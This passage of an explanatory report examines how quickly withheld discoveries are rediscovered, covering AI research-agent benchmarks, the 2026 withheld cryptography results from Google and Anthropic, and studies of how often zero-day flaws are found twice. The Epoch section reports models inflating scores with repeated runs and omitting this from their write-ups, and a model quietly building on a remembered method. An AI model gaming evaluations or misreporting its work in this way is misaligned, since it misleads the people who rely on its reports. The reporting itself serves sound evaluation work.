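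A separate model, GPT-5.2, breaks the agent's conclusion and the published finding into single claims and compares them. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's claims that match the paper, and recall (R) is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The score combines the two:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

None of the agents reached 50 overall, even with GPT-5, then one of the best models. An agent with 60% precision and 40% recall would score 48. The agents mostly failed at planning the research and drawing conclusions, and less often at writing or running the code.

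The same agent's scores also varied widely from run to run. This is worse for someone keeping a secret than a consistently middling score. If an agent finds the secret in one run out of five, ten runs have an 89% chance of finding it at least once, although the seeker then has to work out which of the ten reports to believe.

Newer models in a better system did much more. Du and Chung tested Station, a simulated research community, in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026). Three of its six agents run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5, and they read and build on one another's papers. A supervising agent discourages them from dropping a line of research too early. They must also stop periodically to consider whether human researchers would find their work important.

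Du and Chung chose three papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had picked for oral presentation, and split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. They then gave AI agents each paper's main question and the materials for experiments, but no internet access. Station recovered 62.7% of the parts on average. AI Scientist-v2, an earlier research system, recovered between 14.4% and 20.6% with the same models, and a team of agents in OpenAI's Codex recovered 15.4%.

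The way people organise a set of models can triple how much they find. A secret that is safe from current models in their usual software may therefore become unsafe when someone writes better software, even if the models stay the same.

The 62.7% measures only recall, so it is not directly comparable with FIRE-Bench's scores. Each Station report runs to about 8,000 words, and wrong claims in it do not lower the score. The agents also did best on the shallower findings. One paper showed that a program which had learned a box-pushing game forms internal plans. Station's agents found where the program represents its plans, but missed that it plans in both directions. They recovered 75.8% of that paper's findings, but only 41.9% of the findings in a task where they had to train the networks themselves.

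Contamination, the presence of the answer or strong clues to it in a model's training data or in the materials it is given, is a serious worry. Cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training. The box-pushing paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a year before the other two, and it got the highest score. Chung also co-wrote it, so he knew the answer well when the test was set up. But memory can't fully explain that score, because the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the paper in AI Scientist-v2.

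Du and Chung also gave Station's agents two questions without choosing a paper for them to match. One was about subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up another model's preference, such as a liking for cats, by training on strings of numbers that the other model wrote. The agents found that the preference transfers best when the set of adjustable parameters is neither very small nor very large. Human researchers reported the same finding in a paper released after the agents' training data ended. The other question was about errors in models that interpret images. The agents proposed a fix similar to one that another human team published, also after the cutoff.

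These two matches are the closest the study comes to independent rediscovery, but Du and Chung found them by searching the agents' output for interesting results, so they don't give a success rate. Agreement with a human paper also doesn't guarantee that a finding is correct. In the title of a post that Du and Chung cite, Lawrence Feng claims that subliminal learning happens at every size if the training settings are right. If that is true, the agents and the human researchers may have made the same mistake.

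### A training method the models had not seen

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could find a useful method that was missing from their training data. The method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduced in January 2026. When a language model is trained to program, the training usually uses only whether each attempt passed. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as an error message. The model processes its failed attempt again with the feedback included, which improves its predictions of what it should have written. Training then moves the model towards those better predictions.

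Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch scored the results by how much they improved training, so a method quite unlike SDPO could have scored just as well.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and at similar training times it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

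Both models had also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance, so the best of many runs looks better than a typical one even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. A rival who ran such an agent might receive a confident report of a discovery that the agent had not made.

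Fable 5's result may also understate what the model can do. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic screened prompts to the model for topics including AI model engineering, and either refused flagged prompts or sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Owen and Bye's summary doesn't say whether this affected Epoch's runs.

Epoch later gave the task to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score yet, but both models' training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of remembering it. Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built its method on a partial version of SDPO without saying so. Its score therefore can't show whether newer models have become better at discovery. A fair comparison would need a different method, published after the models' training data ended, and the test would have to be replaced in the same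 way for each new generation of models.

In the contaminated runs, Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and neither that run nor those of the newer models matched the original result. So even a seeker who has the idea may still need to do a lot of work to make it perform, and a leak of the idea alone may not end the holder's advantage at once.

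### Two papers that nobody had published

The surest way to keep an answer out of the training data is to use one that is still unpublished. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) worked with the researchers who wrote two papers then under review at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. These researchers wrote a central research question for an agent without hinting at promising approaches. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model usage, a GPU budget and full web access. The same researchers graded the paper it wrote as they would a conference submission.

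One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data going into a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built to handle. The agent's papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

Both sets of human authors noted that the agents' early hypotheses resembled the humans' own first approaches. But the agents then tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the first results were poor. In the detection project, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of signal it had been looking for didn't exist. One of the human authors called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

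The agent decided that there was nothing to find, which is close to the mistake that kept people from looking for public-key encryption before James Ellis. The agent's owner could have started another agent, but would have needed to know that the first had given up too soon.

More money would probably not have helped, since both agents left over half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewers in the agents' own review process spotted many of the faults that the human authors later found, and never accepted a draft. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used more realistic data but spent its $3,000 in just over two days and failed in much the same ways.

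A publishable paper is a stricter standard than rediscovery, because someone seeking a secret doesn't care whether the write-up is clear or cites enough earlier work. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and there were only two papers. The lead researchers disclose that they doubted AI would soon improve itself in a runaway fashion, which might have influenced how they read the logs. But they published the reviews and most of the records, and their main finding, that neither agent made substantial progress on its question, doesn't depend on the grades.

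### What the question gives away

The systems generally did better when the testers gave them more.

| Test | Models | What the system received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-scientist | Gemini | A question and a paper containing part of the answer | Correct hypothesis ranked first |
| Kosmos | Edison Scientific's agents | The original data and an objective | Three findings reproduced |
| FIRE-Bench | GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet | A question, datasets and a measure | Under 50 F1 |
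| Station | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | A question and experimental materials | 62.7% of findings recovered |
| Epoch AI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | A goal and a method to beat | 15% of the human gain for Sol, none for Fable 5 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | A research question, without hints | Graded 2 and 1 out of 6 |

This pattern is tentative because the models and the scoring also differ. But a question can easily give away part of its answer. Station's agents were asked whether a game-playing program forms internal plans and how those plans guide it, which suggests that it does form them. The FIRE-Bench question about long inputs already identifies position as the thing to vary. Epoch's task contained no such hint pointing to SDPO.

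Real rivals also differ in what they already know. A rival who knows only that a company's new model is better at programming is in roughly the same position as Epoch's agents were. If he also hears that the company found a use for error messages, he is much closer to the answer. The first step for holders in applying these results to their own secrets is therefore to establish what their rivals already know.

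Scoring by resemblance to the paper may give no credit to a system that finds another route to the same advantage, although that system would have ended the holder's lead. It may also give credit for a vague statement that happens to match one in the paper. For a secret that gives someone a practical ability, Epoch's approach of measuring what the result can do is a better guide.

Selective reporting is harder to correct for. If twenty laboratories each try an unpublished question on a system that succeeds 10% of the time, there is an 88% chance that at least one will get a startling match, and that match will make the news. About eighteen failures will probably go unreported. Kirgis and colleagues make the same complaint about AI-written papers, since a developer can submit many to a conference and mention only those the conference accepts.

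*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports every run of a system that picks its own topics, including 13 from its development. All five final runs produced a complete paper, and AI reviewers rated these at or near the level of a conference workshop. A good blind rediscovery test would also report every run, and would use many unpublished answers. Ideally, someone who doesn't know the answers would write the questions. Some questions should have no answer, to measure how often the system claims a discovery when there is none to make.

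### Which parts of the work AI systems can do

Rediscovery involves choosing a question, proposing an idea, running the experiments and recognising when one has worked. Current systems are uneven across these.

AI systems' clearest strength is running experiments. Kirgis and colleagues' agents rented and repaired GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and got past every technical obstacle except one bug in the software that controlled the agents. Of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents found it much harder to design an experiment that could settle the question.

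The systems are also good at proposing ideas that combine published ones. There is much less evidence that they can invent a method unlike anything in the literature. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect had several models try, without internet access, to speed up the training of a small language model. Some did far better than others, but none found a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled known ones. Known techniques can still be enough to set a record. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable 5 beat the speed record for training a small image classifier by borrowing a technique from elsewhere. A secret that combines known methods is therefore easier for these systems to find than one that requires a new method.

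Choosing the question is the least tested step, because the tester nearly always chooses it for the system. When Fujimura changed the one or two sentences that set the research area, the topics the system chose shifted a great deal. Du and Chung asked an author of the box-pushing paper to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper. He gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5 and found that they focused on minor details. This weakness helps to protect a secret that nobody suspects exists, but not the answer to a famous open problem. In the unclonable encryption case, people heard the question in a talk and gave it to the model.

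The systems failed most often at recognising success. Some announced a discovery they hadn't made, and others abandoned ideas that deserved a better test. Newer models have the same trouble in *EurekaBench*, in which Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 26 scientific problems that human researchers had partly solved. The agents had to find a mechanism that predicts the data and explains them. GPT-6 Astra's predictions scored 47.4%, close to the human solutions' 48.8%, but its mechanisms supported only 29.4% of the insights that experts had listed, against 69.7% for the human ones. Claude Fable 5.1's mechanisms supported 42.4%, up from 26.9% for Claude Opus 4.8.

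The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because the list drew partly on what human researchers had already found and each agent had only four hours. But the agents may have been trained on some of the source papers. Ten of Astra's 26 mechanisms broke basic scientific constraints, such as assumptions any expert in the field would make, while none of the human ones did.

Judgement matters less when a computer can check the answer. An agent that thinks it has broken a cipher can try to decipher a message, and a proof-checking program can reject a bad proof. The agent can then make a thousand attempts and keep only those that pass. Competing explanations of how DNA moves between bacteria can't be tested as easily. If two secrets are equally hard to think of, the one with a quick and reliable test will therefore probably be discovered sooner.

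These weaknesses may not last long. In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts at choosing experiments efficiently on the TasteVal test. In November the evaluation group METR found that the abilities AI research depends on were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Epoch's figure of 15% comes from a model released in July, and nobody has yet published a clean repeat of the test with the models released in November.

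## What happened to the cryptographic results that were withheld in 2026?

In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld real results about encryption, and outsiders tried to work out what the companies had found. These cases are a harder test of secrecy than a blind rediscovery test, because nobody controlled what the outsiders knew.

### Google's quantum circuits

Much of the world's encryption and every Bitcoin payment rely on elliptic curves. Here, a curve is an enormous set of points with a rule for adding any two to get a third. A user picks a secret number k, adds up k copies of a public point P, and publishes the total, Q = kP. Shortcuts make it practical to compute Q even when k has nearly 80 digits, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover k from Q.

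A large enough quantum computer could do it, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Researchers measure the resources required in logical qubits, the machine's error-corrected units of memory, and Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive kind of quantum operation. The attack needs roughly a thousand logical qubits. The record in July 2026 was just under 100, according to Bischoff's Scientific American article *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*.

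In about June 2025, Gidney, a Google researcher, found a way to carry out the attack with what he estimates is a tenth of the resources. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he explains that he had published similar improvements before, since defenders need to know what resources an attack requires, but that this time people questioned whether he should. He puts the chance of code-breaking quantum computers existing within years at between 10% and 50%. Some companies, especially hardware makers, could not replace their encryption that quickly, and a detailed design might then help attackers more than defenders.

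On 31 March 2026, Google published the computing resources needed for the attack, along with a proof that it had a circuit (a full list of operations for a quantum computer) that could carry out the attack with those resources. It kept the circuit secret. Google's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company consulted the US government and wanted others to be able to verify the weakness without getting instructions for exploiting it.

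Google used a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove they have something without revealing it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a toy example. Someone runs a program to add two private numbers, 2 and 3, then publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran. Anyone can check the proof, but they can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

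In Google's case, the private input was the circuit for adding two points on the curve, which makes up nearly all of the attack. The program simulated the circuit on 9,024 test inputs, stopped if any answer was wrong, and counted the qubits and gates. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reused this method and explains that the program computes the test inputs from the circuit itself, so nobody can design a circuit to pass tests known in advance. A circuit that gave a wrong answer 1% of the time would pass every test with a probability of 0.99^9024, or less than one in 10^39.

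On 17 April, the security firm Trail of Bits published a forged proof, for a circuit with no Toffoli gates, that Google's original software accepted. Keegan Ryan had found bugs that let a circuit include operations that the software didn't count. Google fixed the bugs, which were in the software rather than the mathematics, and its scientific claims stood.

The forgery revealed nothing about Google's circuit, but Ryan did narrow down where the secret probably lay. In earlier designs, the step that used the most resources was a kind of division, and a well-known way of doing it takes about 512 extra qubits. A circuit as small as Google's would have to avoid using that many. Google had published its circuit's resource requirements to help defenders plan, and within three weeks an outsider had used them to identify the problem that the hidden method must solve.

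On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published a complete design, with the code to build it, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. Schrottenloher (2026) reports that the circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but up to a tenth fewer Toffoli gates.

Schrottenloher got the main idea from Google. A quantum computer has to be able to run its operations backwards, so it can't simply discard its intermediate results, and multiplication produces many of them. A few months before the announcement, Gidney's team had published a compact way to multiply as part of an unrelated algorithm. Their method keeps a short record of the steps and replays them later instead of storing many of the intermediate numbers. They had used it on polynomials, and Schrottenloher adapted it to the whole numbers that elliptic curves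 need. Gidney writes that his team knew anyone could work out what the proof hid by reading their earlier papers, and that they didn't expect the secret to last the year.

A person worked out the secret by inference, and AI plays no part in Gidney's account. The secret lasted about a year from Gidney's discovery. Nobody publicly matched the result in the ten months before the announcement, but someone did within the next two. That fits the idea that announcing a result prompts others to look for it, although the paper that gave the method away was only a few months old in March.

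Gidney now thinks Google should have published the circuit. He argues that so few people work on quantum computing that announcing a solution without sharing it could easily multiply the number working on a problem by a hundred. Those people would also know that a solution exists. And in a world that already had large quantum computers, criminals could learn from the proof whom to threaten for the method.

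Bischoff also concludes that the secrecy backfired, but the dates don't support her claim that the algorithm stayed secret for "only a few days". In the first few weeks outsiders forged the proof, which is different from learning the circuit. Gidney's argument better supports the conclusion that the secrecy backfired, because it explains how the secrecy itself could have sped up rediscovery.

### What AI agents did with the idea

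AI contributed to the Google case afterwards. On 30 May, the company Eigen Labs opened ECDSA.Fail, a public contest to find more efficient circuits for adding points on an elliptic curve. More than a hundred people took part with their AI agents. An entry's score was its number of qubits multiplied by its average number of Toffoli gates, and lower scores were better.

| Circuit | Published | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Product |
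|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | March | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 3.2 billion |
| Google, fewest gates | March | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 3.0 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | June | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 2.9 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | June | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.7 billion |
| Best contest entry by 26 July | July | 1,151 | 1.3 million | 1.5 billion |
| The same entry, adapted to a full attack | September | 1,162 | 1.7 million | 2.0 billion |

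The contest was easier than the real problem because one of the two points was ordinary data, not quantum data. The last row shows the result without that advantage, which is still about a third below Google's best product.

Long and colleagues found no case in the contest's records of an agent discovering the record-and-replay idea independently. Entries that used it appeared only after Schrottenloher's paper. But the contest had been open for only about two days when the paper appeared, and few people were taking part, so this is weak evidence that the agents couldn't have found the idea.

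Once the agents had the idea, they improved on it quickly. They wrote and tested circuits, a program checked every entry, and people chose directions and noticed when a line of work had stalled. When progress stopped, restarting it often took someone with a different model, tools or background. This supports the earlier point that ten seekers who share one model count as fewer than ten independent seekers.

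Google's circuits used two to three times fewer qubits and two to three times fewer gates than the best earlier design, which dated from 2023. Contestants then cut the product of Google's qubit and gate counts by a third to a half in eight weeks. But nobody ran the same contest without AI, and a hundred new people would have sped up the work even without it.

AI agents have kept working on the problem. Claude models, directed by the authors, did the search and built the circuits for *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (November 2026). According to Quantum Zeitgeist, the company WarpSpeed announced a circuit with a product of 1.2 billion, which its AI had helped to find, and certified it with another zero-knowledge proof.

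Defenders lost little when Google's secret came out, because they had known since March what computing resources the attack would need. They may even have gained. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) argues that security teams could now check the estimates themselves. Two months was far too short to replace much encryption anyway. US guidance asks federal agencies to move the digital signatures in sensitive systems to new methods by 2031. Everyone else was protected in June because nobody had a large enough quantum computer.

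### Anthropic's lattice papers

Agencies are moving to new methods called post-quantum cryptography, and the leading kind uses lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy with a good description of the grid, but extremely hard with the bad description an attacker has. Some systems use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern keeps the keys small. The US standards body NIST based two of its standards on these, ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026).

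Unreleased Claude models found a new quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026).

The secret lasted nine days. According to the timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog on 25 November that he was virtually certain the AI laboratories were withholding cryptographic discoveries. Two days later he added that the result he knew about was theoretical and put no current system in imminent danger, but that he couldn't rule out rumours of something worse. By 28 November the Guardian was reporting that laboratories held findings that might upend internet security. Aaronson defended his posts by saying that readers had asked him directly and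 he had refused to lie.

On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had received a briefing that included Anthropic's paper, posted a cryptographic hash of its title. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, changing a single letter gives a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to calculate the text from the string. Once the paper was out, anyone could hash its title and compare the two strings to check whether Hoskinson had known the title in November.

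A hash hides a text only if nobody can guess it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Michael DeBono used Gemini and Claude Fable to try every title that seemed plausible. He could rule out each wrong guess because its hash didn't match. Titles in this field draw on a small technical vocabulary. If a title had eight places to fill and ten plausible choices for each, an ordinary computer could hash all 100 million possibilities within minutes. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string, called a salt, to the title before hashing it. He could have published the salt later along with the title.

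The match appeared at 7:10 a.m. on 30 November. The title begins "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices" and then names the type of structured lattice. From the title alone, Aaronson could explain to his readers that day what the paper claimed. He could not explain how the algorithm worked, and wrote that he would have to wait for Anthropic to release the paper, which it did at about 6 p.m.

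The secrecy therefore ended in stages. First, people who had been told about the result leaked that it existed. DeBono then inferred roughly what it was. AI helped considerably by supplying guesses in the language of specialists, and the hash made each guess quick to test. The method itself stayed secret until Anthropic published it, and there is no sign that anyone rediscovered it first. It's unclear whether the rumours hastened publication.

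### What the lattice algorithm threatens

The cryptographers Anthropic consulted included members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 experts from universities and companies. The panel's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published alongside the papers, concluded that the algorithm is not currently a practical threat to ML-KEM or ML-DSA.

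Two numbers describe the size of a structured lattice. It consists of k components, each of size n. Leaving out smaller factors, the algorithm's running time is

n^(poly(k) log n)

where poly(k) stands for some fixed polynomial in k. With k held constant, this grows far more slowly than an exponential as n increases. Take the simplest version, n^(log₂ n). When n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, the running time rises from 2^100 to 2^121, whereas 2^n would rise from 2^1,024 to 2^2,048.

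But the two standards keep n at 256 and become more secure by increasing k, which makes the new algorithm slower. The panel estimates that even against the smallest versions, the algorithm would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations and are still far from feasible.

Anthropic also reported finding no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on systems with unstructured lattices. Three other papers released the same day raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. The long-term outlook for structured lattices has changed, however. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows yet whether the improved attack will work at the sizes people use. Aaronson is more pessimistic. He thinks this family of problems can no longer count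 as hard for quantum computers, and notes that impractical algorithms often get faster.

Reviewers used the two weeks of partial secrecy to estimate the resources the attack would need, with help from AI models, so their assessment was ready when the papers came out. Two weeks was enough in this case because defenders needed to assess the attack, not repair anything. The reviewers advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine schemes based on different mathematics. Ryan told people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change was more likely than the algorithm to cause a security failure.

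A published result can also expose others that follow from it. OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 26 October that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. By 21 November, the cryptographer Nigel Smart had a ChatGPT-written derivation of consequences for cryptography. The Cryptography Incident Review Group mentions attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's disproof. These attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time and are unrelated to Anthropic's algorithm.

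An expert using a chatbot took less than four weeks to derive a consequence of the theorem, though this wasn't a rediscovery, because nobody was withholding Smart's result. Google had made a similar inference possible when it published its multiplication method and then tried to hide what the method could do to elliptic curves. Someone who publishes one result and withholds what follows from it may not be able to keep it secret for long, although we can't tell from Smart's single success how often attempts to derive such consequences fail.

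### The December warnings

On 2 December the NSA told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day it issued a joint statement with CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, and the White House's cyber office. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) summarises the statement as saying that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect some of the cryptography in use, and that there was no immediate, widespread threat. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare, endorsed the guidance.

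NIST followed with a statement on 3 December. It said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, told organisations to accelerate their plans aggressively, and promised earlier dates for retiring the older standards. It did not name any algorithm at risk or describe the undisclosed findings.

Mowshowitz, citing reports in the Financial Times and The Information, says OpenAI and Anthropic each made unpublished findings, separate from the lattice papers, that led to the warnings. Neither company has said publicly what it found.

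Outsiders immediately began to work out the secret from the advice. Andy Wang (2026) points out in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that organisations that couldn't yet switch to post-quantum methods were to use the strongest options on a list the NSA had approved in 2015. That suggested the options on the list were still safe. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the algorithms the NSA had flagged with those it had not, and inferred that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers.

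Other hints supported this. The security expert Bruce Schneier said he had heard from a reliable source that someone had broken P-256, a 256-bit curve used across much of the internet. He cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They call a cipher broken when an attack beats its promised level of security, even if the attack is still impractical. Also on 3 December, Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from P-256.

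No official has confirmed any of this, and some of the hints conflict. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had been briefed, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Wang, citing the Financial Times, says it was not. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

If Valsorda is right, people working without AI inferred the target of the attack within a day of the advisory. The method was still secret on 5 December, but anyone looking for it now had good reason to believe it existed and a fairly good idea of where to look. OpenAI's agents had started on the Navier–Stokes problem with less information than that. The hints were hard to avoid, because an organisation can't replace a weak algorithm without knowing which one it is. The vagueness was also risky, and Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades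 and take important systems down.

AI created these secrets, since the discoveries came from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both reportedly had findings, but it's less clear whether they found the same thing, and no dates are public. If they independently found the same weakness, other laboratories with comparable models could probably find it soon. We can learn little from the case about how fast the weaknesses would be rediscovered if each company found a different one.

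Wang suspects that the NSA has known of the weakness since 2015 or earlier. The agency's 2015 list left out P-256 and kept a larger curve, and he thinks it is warning the public now because AI models can find the same attack. If he is right, AI-automated research ended a secret that had lasted at least eleven years, and this would be the clearest case of such rediscovery so far. But the evidence is weak, because an agency might choose a larger curve simply for a wider margin of safety. Soghoian says only people with access to classified information can know. IBM's designers took about twenty years to confirm what they had known about differential cryptanalysis, so the public may wait a long time for an answer.

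## How long do software flaws stay secret?

Records of rediscovery are much better for software flaws than for weaknesses in encryption. Thousands of people search the same widely used programs for mistakes that would let an intruder in. Many report what they find to the program's maintainers, sometimes for a reward called a bug bounty, and the maintainers log the date. When two people report the same flaw, the log shows how many days apart the reports came.

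A vulnerability is a flaw that opens a program to attack, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no public fix, or patch. Governments keep some zero-days secret for spying, and the United States has a formal procedure for deciding which to keep and which to report to the software's maker. Keeping one is riskier if somebody else will soon find it, and two 2017 studies estimated how soon that happens. Both cover a period before AI did much of the searching for vulnerabilities.

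### A private stock of exploits

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, examined 207 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016 from a private group referred to as BUSBY. Ablon and Bogart thought the exploits fairly typical of what a sophisticated government might hold. Outsiders had since found and made public about 40% of the flaws these exploits used.

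Ablon and Bogart estimated how long flaws stay secret from 127 exploits with a known starting date and a clear status. Many were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only the exposed ones would have given too low a figure. They instead used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. A quarter of the flaws became public within 1.5 years and half within about 5, while a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.5 years. The average was 6.9 years, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8. The type of flaw and the operating system made no clear difference, although the sample may have been too small to show one.

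The study also reports that about 5.8% of a stock of exploits becomes public in a year. People often quote this figure alongside the average life of 6.9 years, but a steady loss of 5.8% a year would give an average life of about 17 years. The mismatch seems to come from how Ablon and Bogart calculated the two numbers. The 5.8% is the median of yearly figures that varied a lot, and the stock included exploits that the lifetime estimate left out, such as those for flaws that programmers had unknowingly removed while rewriting code. An average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a loss of about 14% a year, which is probably the better guide for a flaw that others can still find, and is a little above Clancy's rough figure of 10% for important academic results.

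None of these figures includes rediscoveries that were kept secret. If a foreign intelligence agency found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, the study would count the flaw as still secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government hoarding worry most about this case.

Some people in the trade also thought 6.9 years was too long. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. BUSBY's purchases fit his estimate better. Of the nine exploits it bought from outsiders, seven became public, after an average of just under a year and a half. Nine is a small sample, but perhaps when one person is selling a flaw, other people are finding it too.

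### Two reports of the same flaw

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used maintainers' records instead. They collected 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all rated high or critical, and counted how many at least two separate parties had reported.

| Software | Years | Vulnerabilities | Share with more than one finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
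| Android (phone system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 12.7% |

These figures come from a revised version of the study. The original gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted some duplicates that Google's automatic testing had generated or that one person had submitted twice.

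The revised figures may still be too low. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so later rediscoveries are rarely counted. The records also miss some rediscoveries made before a patch. In 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta.

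The 12.7% is therefore not a yearly rate. Most second reports came soon after the first. Within a month of the first report, somebody else had reported 13.9% of the Android flaws and 6.9% of the Chrome flaws. Within three months, the shares were 20.2% and 9.5%. Ablon and Bogart's three-month figure was under 1%, which Herr and colleagues argue is too low.

Both results could be right, because the studies cover different flaws and different finders. Herr and colleagues counted a match between any two parties, while Ablon and Bogart compared one private group, BUSBY, with the public. The maintainers' records include only flaws that someone had reported, and many of these were probably easy to find. BUSBY picked flaws that would be useful in attacks. Ablon and Bogart suggest that groups like BUSBY look for different flaws than public bug hunters do, and that they read more code by hand and use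 less automatic testing.

Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, also suggest that some kinds of flaw are found independently more often than others. Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had been reported more than once, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two categories. A plausible explanation for all this is that people who search the same program with the same tools find the easy flaws within weeks of one another, while a flaw they all miss can last for years.

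Hoarded flaws can also leak. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools taken from the NSA, including one that made the WannaCry worm possible. Herr and colleagues note that only one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak had already been found by others.

### What happened when everyone could search with AI

By 2026 people no longer needed much training to look for flaws. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and said that some now received hundreds at once. The security list for Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, received two or three reports a week in 2024 and five or ten a day by March 2026, according to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*. Many reports were worthless.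 The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, closed its bug bounty in January after the share of valid reports fell from above 15% to below 5%.

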